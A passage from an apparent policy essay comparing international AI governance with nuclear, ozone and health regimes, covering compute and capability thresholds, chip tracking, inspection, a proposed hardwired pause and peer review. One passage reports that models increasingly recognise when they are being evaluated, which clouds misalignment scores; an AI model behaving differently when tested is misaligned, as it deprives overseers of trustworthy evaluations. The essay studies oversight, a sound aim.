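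Lowering SB 53's compute threshold might not have made the Hugging Face hack reportable. McCandlish said the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on that threshold, and California did say that the hack fell short of the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). But SB 53 also has a harm threshold, and loss of control over a model is generally reportable only if it causes death or injury.

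Any compute threshold will also need regular updating. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, and it can apply the same rules to a powerful model that falls below it. An earlier version of California's SB 53 gave the state's attorney general a similar power, but legislators removed it when they narrowed the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. From 2027 a state department will report each year on whether the definitions need changing, but the legislature will have to change them. The European arrangement is better suited to AI.

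### Could another number work better?

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using pretraining loss as the trigger. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would agree on limits and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This proposal is the closest thing in AI to a carbon budget because it would set measurable limits on the whole frontier.

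Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data but thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit, mainly because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The figures below come from IT之家's report on his article, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score combines many tests, and lower loss means better prediction.

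| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Unlike tonnes of carbon dioxide, computing operations and points of loss have no fixed relation to danger.

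### Triggers based on capability

A duty could instead begin when tests show that a model can do something dangerous. Dangerous capabilities are what regulators care about, but the tests are not yet reliable enough to be the only trigger. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities involved in AI research are getting harder to measure. Scores can also depend on the set-up, as Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3, so a change of set-up alone could move a model across a threshold.

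A further problem is that models can recognise when they are being tested. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, its smallest current model, to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that the models had also become more aware of being evaluated, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

Even evaluators with excellent access can be unsure whether a company has crossed a safety threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential data, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI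 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had probably already crossed its threshold. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

When safety tests are unreliable, regulators can impose duties on a developer whenever the tests cannot rule out that its model is dangerous. This gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests, whereas it would benefit from weak tests if duties began only once a test proved the danger. Some developers have already added safeguards against biological misuse because they could not rule it out. This approach will place unnecessary safeguards on some harmless models, which seems acceptable for the few dangers that could kill very large numbers of people.

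The best arrangement is probably to use compute and company size to decide who must be tested, and the test results to decide what else they must do. Any developer planning a training run of more than 10²⁵ operations would register it and give evaluators access. Registration would be a small burden, so it wouldn't matter much if the threshold also covered some harmless models. The largest developers would have to do this for all their leading models, including internal ones, however much compute they used. A developer stays in place as its models change, so it is the closest equivalent in AI to a nuclear site.

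### The standards that exist in 2026

The most detailed common standard is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies to models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Companies that sign must assess four dangers, including loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, and decide in advance what risk they will accept. They must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. Signing is voluntary, but the duties the code covers are law, and a company that doesn't sign must show that it meets them another way. An IAEA guide works in much the same way once a country has adopted the requirement it explains how to meet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

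A network of government institutes is working on common methods for testing AI models. It began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, and has run joint tests to find out why different teams get different results from the same model. The work is slow but necessary, and the network is the nearest AI equivalent of the IAEA's technical committees. But it cannot set binding rules, and China is not a member.

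Companies still set most of the thresholds that matter, and their thresholds differ. Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for those that could open new ones. Meta reserved its strictest response for a model that would "uniquely" enable one of its catastrophic scenarios. A model that only matched a rival's dangerous abilities might therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not Meta's. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry standards body, which could at least give these companies common definitions.

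American states have moved closer together, with California, New York and Illinois all enacting frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes California's approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. This is sensible while nobody knows which practices work best, but it lets each company define unacceptable risk for itself. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state laws with the EU code and the Seoul commitments, and found that their approaches were similar but that they covered different companies and models.

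Voluntary standards are also starting to enter AI law, much as the IAEA's texts entered nuclear law. Under a California law signed in September 2026, AI auditors will have to register and describe their procedures with reference to standards such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The law doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. In November a state panel recommended mandatory independent tests and state safety standards that refer to national and international ones, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If the legislature agrees, California will need an international standard to refer to, but there isn't yet one for dangerous capabilities in frontier models that all the main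 developers accept.

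## Monitoring and verifying compliance

Even if every frontier developer accepted the same standard for dangerous capabilities, each government would want to know whether the others were enforcing it. Verification means that someone other than the reporting party checks whether that party has kept a commitment. In the nuclear regime, inspectors measure dangerous material inside the country that holds it. In the climate and ozone regimes, states report their own figures, and scientists can check some of them against measurements of the atmosphere. AI verification would probably have to rely on inspections, as the nuclear regime does, although it is much harder to draw conclusions from AI chips than from plutonium.

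### How nuclear safeguards work

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares to the IAEA how much nuclear material it has, where it is, and how each facility is laid out. Inspectors check the declared layout against the building, because an undeclared pipe could carry material past the monitoring instruments.

The agency and the state then agree on zones, called material balance areas, and the operator measures whatever enters or leaves each one. The state passes these records to the agency. About once a year the operator counts everything in the zone. Inspectors check the count by weighing containers, measuring their radiation and sending samples to a laboratory, and compare the result with the records:

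*Material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock*

The difference between the amount of nuclear material in a plant's records and the amount measured is almost never zero, because instruments have errors and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. Inspectors have to judge whether the difference is larger than these causes would explain.

Between counts of nuclear material, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A broken seal shows that someone may have opened a container, and a camera records whether anyone moved it. If the seal is intact and the footage shows that nobody moved the container, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again.

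The International Atomic Energy Agency sets the intensity of its inspections partly by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). Its timeliness goal for detecting a diversion is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which a state could turn into bomb parts within weeks. The goal is three months for plutonium still in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, because a state would need longer to make those usable.

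Accounting works less well at very large plants. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel. A measurement error of 1%, which is normal for such a plant, would leave 80 kg in doubt, or ten significant quantities. The safeguards at Rokkasho therefore include an on-site laboratory and automatic instruments along the production line.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

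Until 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same site. Iraq's accounts were accurate for the material it had declared, so checking them more carefully would not have exposed the programme.

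The agency's board responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to accept. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its factories that make enrichment equipment and its fuel-cycle research, even where no nuclear material is involved. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for buildings on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces and have a laboratory look for particles of enriched uranium, which can remain for years after the work has stopped. The state may cover equipment or documents to protect commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still answer their questions. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force.

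Inspectors often need someone to tell them where to look. The IAEA inspected Iran's secret nuclear work and found the country in violation only after an Iranian opposition group exposed the work in 2002, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares the IAEA with four other arrangements. The most instructive contrast is with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under that treaty until defectors revealed it. The United States later rejected a proposed verification system for the treaty, partly because inspections might have exposed companies' secrets.

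The strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow offer a more useful model for AI. Under START I, in force from 1994, each side could station inspectors around the clock at certain of the other's weapons factories. They checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold a missile covered by the treaty. Inspectors could count the missiles leaving a factory without learning how they were made, and a chip manufacturer would want roughly the same arrangement.

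Legal powers are worth little if nobody uses them. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that the chemical weapons inspectorate can launch a "challenge inspection" at 12 hours' notice, but no state has yet requested one. The inspectorate relies more on routine inspections. An AI agency should also rely mainly on inspections that happen automatically, because a special inspection requires one government to publicly accuse another.

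### Checking reports against the air

Officials compile a climate inventory mostly by multiplying the amount of an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by the emissions that each tonne typically produces. Outside experts can check the method, but they depend heavily on the state's own statistics, which can be wrong even when the state isn't trying to cheat. In 2015 China revised its coal consumption figures for some earlier years upwards by as much as 17%. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2022 that methane emissions from the energy industry were about 70% higher than governments had reported.

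Scientists can check some emissions inventories by measuring gases in the air and using weather models to work out where they came from. This is difficult for carbon dioxide because plants and oceans release and absorb so much of it. It is much easier for CFC-11, a chemical once common in insulating foam, because it has no natural source and stays in the air for decades.

The Montreal Protocol ended almost all production of CFC-11 by 2010, and states had reported close to none since 2006. But in May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the gas's concentration in the atmosphere had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as before. They calculated that annual emissions were about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, higher than in the previous decade. Old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain the increase, so new production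 was the likely cause.

Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 foam companies in China had admitted using the chemical. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from island stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, an increase that accounted for 40% to 60% of the global rise. The researchers could not locate the rest because too few stations were downwind of other industrial regions.

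Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal producers. Global emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the increase. Most of the remaining emissions came from old foam and equipment.

The scientists didn't need permission to detect the cheating, which gave them a great advantage over nuclear inspectors. But they published their findings about six years after emissions began to rise. That delay was tolerable for the ozone layer because the damage built up slowly, but an AI developer could train several generations of models in that time.

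AI has no equivalent of the atmosphere, where greenhouse gases can be measured without access to the sites that emit them. A large data centre uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat, and satellite images can show its buildings and cooling equipment, but its heat doesn't reveal what the chips are computing. Observers could find a big undeclared site from outside, but they would need access to learn whether a declared site was following the rules.

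### What inspectors could count for AI

"Verification" could cover many kinds of claims about AI. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer has applied, the results of evaluations, the uses of a model and the size of the computing resources behind it. Inspectors could check the size of the computing resources by counting machines, but to check evaluation results they would have to test the model themselves and would face the same difficulties evaluators already do.

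Plutonium is a good target for inspection because every bomb-maker needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, few states can make it, and nobody can copy it. Model weights can be copied, and so can training methods, which researchers remember when they change employers. AI chips meet all three conditions, so they are the usual candidate for AI's equivalent of fissile material.

AI chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like the uranium itself. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or, if they run for longer, material for a bomb. Enriching uranium doesn't use them up, just as training a model doesn't use up chips. Inspectors at an enrichment plant therefore have to know what the machines are doing as well as how many there are, and AI inspectors would need to know the same about chips.

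Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed an inspection scheme based on chips. Critics such as Afina and Lewis doubt that nuclear methods can work for software, but Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replies that frontier training needs huge, expensive buildings full of scarce chips. He argues that AI suppliers are even more concentrated than nuclear ones. Each export-controlled dual-use nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

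His scheme starts with national regulators. Developers would notify them before a frontier training run and later submit a risk assessment. Operators of the largest data centres would send auditors anonymised usage reports. In one method he describes, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't reply in time, it may be running an undeclared training job. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Inspectors could then visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

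An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. It would grow out of the existing network of government testing institutes, and would try out its own data-centre inspections only in its last phase. Only states with a system certified by the agency could import advanced chips. This design is more realistic than the authority OpenAI described in 2023, because national regulators would do most of the inspecting and the agency would not need power over each model.

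Belfield acknowledged that his case would weaken if algorithms improved greatly or if developers learned to train across many small sites. The first has partly happened. He expected the largest training runs to keep growing, perhaps to 2×10²⁹ operations by 2030. He was right that frontier developers need a great many chips, but Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models makes it less clear that the most dangerous model will come from the largest training run.

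### Following chips from the factory

Several studies from 2026 support his point about suppliers. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the chipmaker TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins advanced chips to memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory they need. The study proposes tracking each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled data centre. According to the study, a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. Inspectors who knew the output of every factory could notice when chips failed to arrive, much as nuclear inspectors notice gaps in the accounts of nuclear material.

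*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that tracking new chip production is considerably easier than finding chips already spread around the world. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore need a census of existing chips. Like nuclear safeguards in 1991, its monitoring would be accurate for what was declared but would miss the rest. The census would have to cover more chips for each year that passes without a registry of new ones.

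A census of chips would be useful even if it missed some. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus (*There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*) that large purchases leave extensive paper trails, partly because businesses claim tax relief on equipment. He estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. A state could hide a few hundred chips in an ordinary building, but hiding 100,000 would be much harder. That many chips of the 2022 generation, with cooling and other equipment, would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city.

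### What the chips are doing

Developers use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers (inference). An inspector who counts the chips and reads the electricity meter would learn how much computing a company did, but not whether it trained a forbidden model. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference, because the developer runs the model many times before training it on its best attempts, and much of this process looks like ordinary inference.

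Ord explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that developers are putting more of their computing into running models (inference) and less into the first stage of training. The consequences for governance depend on whether they use the extra inference to serve customers or to train better models inside the laboratory. An inspectorate that treated all inference as harmless would miss the second case. It would also miss a company that got better results from an old model by letting it reason for longer.

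Researchers are developing ways to prove that chips are doing only inference, for example by repeating a sample of the declared work on trusted machines and comparing the results. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets demanding standards for such checks, and its author knew of no prototype that met them. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that has assessed AI risks for the US government, thinks a deadly accident might lead Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause. But he said in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to verify China's compliance did not yet exist.

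Limits built into the chips might help later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines a much-discussed proposal to limit how fast chips communicate with one another, so that nobody can link enough of them for frontier training. Nobody makes such chips yet, and new designs take years to produce and longer to replace the old ones. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, but such training methods could make the limit much less useful before the chips are in use.

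### How much inspectors would see

The checks that reveal the most about training also expose the most secrets.

| Inspectors check | They learn | The developer exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The number and identity of its chips | Whether any are missing | The size of its computing fleet |
| Power use and how busy the chips are | Whether much computing went unreported | How much work it is doing |
| A sample of the chips' work | Whether they did what the developer declared | Weights and customers' data, unless sealed equipment does the checking |
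| Staff, code and internal messages | Whether researchers are doing banned work | Nearly all its methods |

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a proposal for American and Chinese inspectors to work inside frontier companies in both countries. They could read messages, work logs and code, and monitor how the computers are used, but could not change anything. This could verify detailed rules that counting chips could not, such as a ban on letting AI conduct AI research by itself. It would also show each country's inspectors how its rival builds models. Governments might accept that if they feared the technology more than each other, but they don't yet.

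The second and third rows are better targets for research. An agency could install sealed equipment, which both sides had already examined, at a data centre and have it report only whether the work matched the declaration. Arms-control scientists have developed similar devices that confirm an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. The data-centre equipment would need to be very secure, because AI weights would be far more useful to a thief than a single measurement of a warhead.

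Inspectors could enforce a limit on training without measuring capability, just as nuclear safeguards don't require them to test a bomb. They would have to verify only that nobody had used enough computing to pass the limit. Some critics still consider monitoring beside the point because nobody can verify frontier capability. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* takes that objection seriously and proposes that governments control the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop its development. The more serious difficulty is that the amount of computing needed to reach a given capability keeps falling.

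### The shrinking training run

Consider a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in California's law. A chip of the 2022 generation can do about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. The run therefore needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4×10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

or 29 days on 100,000 chips. An inspector who visited every four weeks, close to the IAEA's one-month goal for separated plutonium, would have a good chance of arriving before it finished.

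Developers also learn to reach the same capability with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that the amount needed falls about sixfold a year. The table applies that rate to the example and assumes that chips don't improve.

| | Operations needed | Days on 100,000 chips | Chips needed for a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | 29 | 100,000 |
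| After one year | 1.7×10²⁵ | 4.8 | about 17,000 |
| After two years | 2.8×10²⁴ | 0.8 | about 2,800 |

After a year, a run could start and finish between two monthly visits. After two years, the run would take less than a day at the original site, or 29 days at a site drawing about 4 megawatts, which is much easier to overlook. Inspections every few hours would be impractical, so an agency would need instruments that monitored the chips continuously. The agency would also have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres.

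Know-how reduces the computing power an AI developer needs much faster than it reduces the plutonium a bomb designer needs. A skilled designer can make do with somewhat less plutonium than a beginner, and critics have long argued that the 8 kg threshold used by nuclear inspectors is too high, but nobody expects the amount needed to fall sixfold every year. In the 1960s an American laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design. Safeguards survived the spread of know-how because a state with a design still needed the material.

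The sixfold rate might not continue under an agreement, because researchers need computing power to test new methods and inspectors might limit that too. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that governments might have to restrict progress in algorithms as well as access to chips. Restricting algorithmic progress would be much more intrusive, since a new algorithm can begin as a few pages of mathematics.

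Know-how also spreads from the leading country to its rivals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. This makes a pause somewhat safer for the United States than it seems, because China would lose a source of ideas, though it would still catch up eventually.

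### How long a pause could last

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how much time the leading country in AI would have to respond if its rival cheated on an agreement. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries agree to stop improving their models while continuing safety research, and the follower starts six months behind. If the follower cheated while the leader complied, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it gets most of its progress from the leader's ideas and would have fewer left to learn from as the gap closed.

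Computing power keeps doubling every six months during this pause, so a country that started cheating later would have more chips to do it with. By the end of the second year, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The leader would have less time to discover the cheating and restart its own work, so both countries would have to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, monitoring costs at least one country more than the agreement is worth to it, so voluntary cooperation cannot last beyond month 18.9. Cooperation can last until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but the agreement fails from the start if it costs twice as much.

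These months should not be read as a forecast, because Gan took several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed others, including what each government would gain from cooperation. His monitoring cost also leaves out the loss of secrets, which may worry governments more than the expense of inspectors. The direction of the result is still plausible, and it poses a problem for the AI Futures Project's plan, in which the United States and China pause for five years. The two countries would have to make monitoring cheaper or the agreement more valuable during the pause. Gan finds that joint safety research would extend cooperation to month 25.5 if each side could verify the other's share.

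The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran rested on similar reasoning. Its negotiators limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium to lengthen the "breakout time", the time the country would need to produce enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. *AI breakout time* applies the concept to a pause in AI development and highlights the importance of how capable models are when the pause begins. More capable models speed up the development of their successors, so a pause at a higher level would leave less time to detect cheating. If this is right, governments that wait for conclusive proof of danger will find their agreement harder to verify.

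### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a proposal for what they call a hardwired pause. They want to stop training new frontier models for about ten years by changing which chips the factories make. Three of them, an economist, a statistician and a philosopher at Berkeley, summarised it in a newspaper column, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday's *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint carried in English. The plan has four parts:

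1. Governments find and register the great majority of existing chips that can train frontier models, and check that nobody is using them to do so.
2. Manufacturers stop making such chips.
3. They make inference-only chips instead, which can run approved models efficiently but are impractical for training.
4. Operators retire the older chips as the new ones replace them.

Users could keep using existing models. Some scientists could still use training-capable chips at internationally governed sites, for declared and transparent research. Chips with a single model built into them already exist, but few customers want hardware tied to a model that will be out of date in months. A pause would remove that objection because the model would stay at the frontier.

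The proposal has an important advantage over inspecting data centres. In Gan's model, a pause becomes harder to verify because computing power keeps growing, and a halt in the production of training-capable chips would stop most of that growth. Inspectors would also cover a few factories instead of hundreds of data centres, and a data centre full of inference-only chips would need much less monitoring. The nuclear regime has done something similar with research reactors. Since 1978 governments have converted or closed more than a hundred that used highly enriched uranium, and most of the converted ones now run on low-enriched fuel. That work has taken decades and is still unfinished, even though the old fuel was not very profitable for anyone.

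Verification would be weakest in the early years of the pause. Inspectors would have to supervise existing chips before the new ones were ready, and Fithian acknowledged to Nautilus that the verification tools still needed development. He thinks the scale of frontier training makes up for this, because a cheater would have to disguise what more than 100,000 chips were doing for months. This argument is convincing for the first year or so, but it weakens as training becomes more efficient. According to the proposal, the possible length of a pause depends on how fast that happens.

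Suppose algorithmic efficiency only doubled each year during a pause, instead of growing sixfold. After ten years, a developer would need about a thousandth of the original computing, so about 100 of the old chips could do what once took 100,000 in the same time. A census is unlikely to find every group of 100 chips. Inspectors would have to destroy or disable nearly all the old chips by then, and even scientific sites would hold enough hardware to train a frontier model. The paper makes a reasonable case that a pause of a few years is feasible, but its claim that a pause could last a decade depends on an assumption about algorithms that chip inspectors cannot enforce.

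A hardwired pause would also stop only some kinds of progress. Companies could still improve what existing models do by giving them better tools or more time to reason, and the plan would provide more chips for this. That limit may be acceptable if the main fear is a new model that nobody can control, but the pause would do less about misuse of models already in service.

The paper covers only the case in which Washington and Beijing both want to pause and each needs proof that the other has done so. Neither currently wants to pause. Governments that doubt they will ever want a pause could still start a registry of new chips, recording each one at the factory and again when it reaches its data centre. The registry would help enforce existing US export controls and reveal few of the developers' secrets. If Washington and Beijing later decided to pause, they would have fewer unrecorded chips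 to find.

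## Peer review of operators and regulators

In peer review, experts from other states or operators assess how a government regulates a technology or how a company runs it, usually without penalties. Most governments won't soon let foreign inspectors check what an AI company's chips are doing, but they may more readily accept reviewers who can only ask questions and give advice. Nuclear safety depends much more on peer review than on international inspection. In the autumn of 2026, two leading AI companies agreed to let outside reviewers work inside them.

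### States reviewing states

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, each state reports on how it carries out its treaty duties, such as giving its nuclear regulator enough money and staff. In the months before the review meeting, the other parties send questions, and the state answers them, all in writing. At the meeting, the parties split into groups that mix states with many reactors and states with few or none. Each state presents its report to its group and takes more questions. The group then lists what the state does well and what it needs to work on, and the other parties expect the state to describe its progress in its next report.

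Reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety don't grade states, and the debates are confidential. The pressure comes from having to explain weaknesses to counterparts from other countries. This can help a regulator that wants to improve, because it can cite the criticism to its finance ministry, but it does little when a government is content with the status quo. The convention requires effective separation between a country's regulator and the bodies that promote nuclear power, yet Japan kept its main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power through the reviews of 2002, 2005 and 2008.

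After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require states to design new plants to prevent long-term contamination outside the site, and to upgrade old ones towards the same goal. The United States opposed the amendment, partly because ratification would take years. In 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration with similar aims instead.

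Governments could copy this process for AI fairly cheaply. Each would report who tests frontier models in its country, with what staff and legal powers, and answer questions from the others. Given the Japanese case, they might ask the United States early on whether its AI testing centre is sufficiently independent of its programme for promoting American AI exports, since in 2025 it put both in the Department of Commerce.

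### The mission to Japan

The IAEA also sends experts to review safety on site, but only when a government invites them. On one type of mission, which began in the 1980s, experts spend up to three weeks at a nuclear plant, watching staff work and comparing what they do with the agency's standards. On another, they examine the national regulator. Each team leaves recommendations, and a smaller team normally returns later to see what has changed. Since 2009 the European Union has required its members to invite a review of their regulators at least every ten years.

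A team reviewed NISA in June 2007. It praised Japan's legal framework as comprehensive and considered NISA effectively independent, suggesting only that the law could make this clearer. It also noted that Japanese law did not require operators to prepare for accidents worse than those the plant's designers had planned for, because the government considered such accidents practically impossible. Operators took these measures voluntarily. The team advised NISA to address such accidents more systematically and to clarify how it divided responsibilities with a second safety body.

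When the tsunami struck in March 2011, NISA was still inside the ministry and severe-accident measures were still voluntary. The Japanese parliament's inquiry called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. Japan created a separate regulator and made severe-accident measures compulsory only after the disaster. An IAEA team next reviewed Japan's regulator in 2016.

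Even if Japan had followed all the mission's advice, the disaster might still have happened, because the team was reviewing the regulator and did not assess the tsunami risk at Fukushima. TEPCO staff had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible there, and the company gave NISA the figure four days before the disaster. Still, a legal duty to prepare for a total loss of power would have given the plant a better chance. The reviewers identified this gap but could not make anyone fix it. They were also too polite about the regulator's lack of independence, which is a common risk when reviewers are guests and may later be reviewed themselves.

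### Why American operators listened to INPO

American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team, which includes staff from other companies, watches operators at work, interviews them and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

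INPO does not publish the grades, but its head presents them to the companies' chief executives at a yearly meeting. An executive whose plant got a poor grade has to sit among peers who know it. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, described this effect in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Companies also face financial pressure, because the industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants, insures only INPO members and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

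The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows that this pressure could reach a company's top leaders, but that it needed the government's power behind it. INPO criticised the plant for years, but the plant did not improve enough. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The following January INPO's president sent the company a scathing letter about its management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. INPO had the expertise to see what was wrong, but the company changed its leaders only after the government had closed the plant.

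American reactors' output has risen since INPO began, from less than 60% of the maximum in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s. INPO probably contributed to this, but the regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram also found in 2012 that deregulation and mergers had raised plants' operating performance by about 10%. Both INPO and the federal inspectors missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel on top of the reactor.

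Confidentiality makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes, but it also prevents the public from knowing whether a company has ignored a bad grade. Campaigners sued for access to INPO reports held by the regulator and lost in 1992. However, the regulator, which has legal powers, can read INPO's findings.

Operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. WANO got Soviet and Western operators to visit one another's plants before the Cold War had ended, but no single regulator or insurer backed it. TEPCO was a member throughout the years before the Fukushima disaster. Afterwards, WANO decided to review every plant at least once every four years and to examine severe accidents and emergency plans more closely.

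### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

Health officials tried to measure readiness more precisely. In 2016 WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review in which a country first scores itself from 1 to 5 on 48 indicators, such as laboratory testing and emergency planning. Foreign experts then visit for about a week and agree on final scores with their hosts. In 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University, working with The Economist's research arm, published the Global Health Security Index, which used public information to score 195 countries without needing an invitation from them. It ranked the United States first and Britain second.

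Both countries then had very high death tolls from COVID-19. Najmul Haider and colleagues found in 2020 that neither set of scores was correlated with how fast countries detected the disease or how many people died. A larger 2022 study in The Lancet, covering 177 countries, also found no meaningful link between the scores and infection or death rates. Countries whose people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

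Comparing countries' scores on the Global Health Security Index with their recorded Covid-19 deaths can mislead, because countries with good laboratories record more of their deaths and rich countries have more old people. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both in 2023 and found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. Some of these researchers had worked on the index, but their corrections are reasonable. The United States still did much worse than its score would predict. The scores probably measure useful capacities, but they could not predict whether leaders would use them.

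A scorecard for AI companies would have the same weakness. Reviewers can check that a company has a safety team, a written framework and a board committee, but they will find it much harder to predict whether its executives will delay a profitable model when the safety team asks.

### Reviewers inside AI companies

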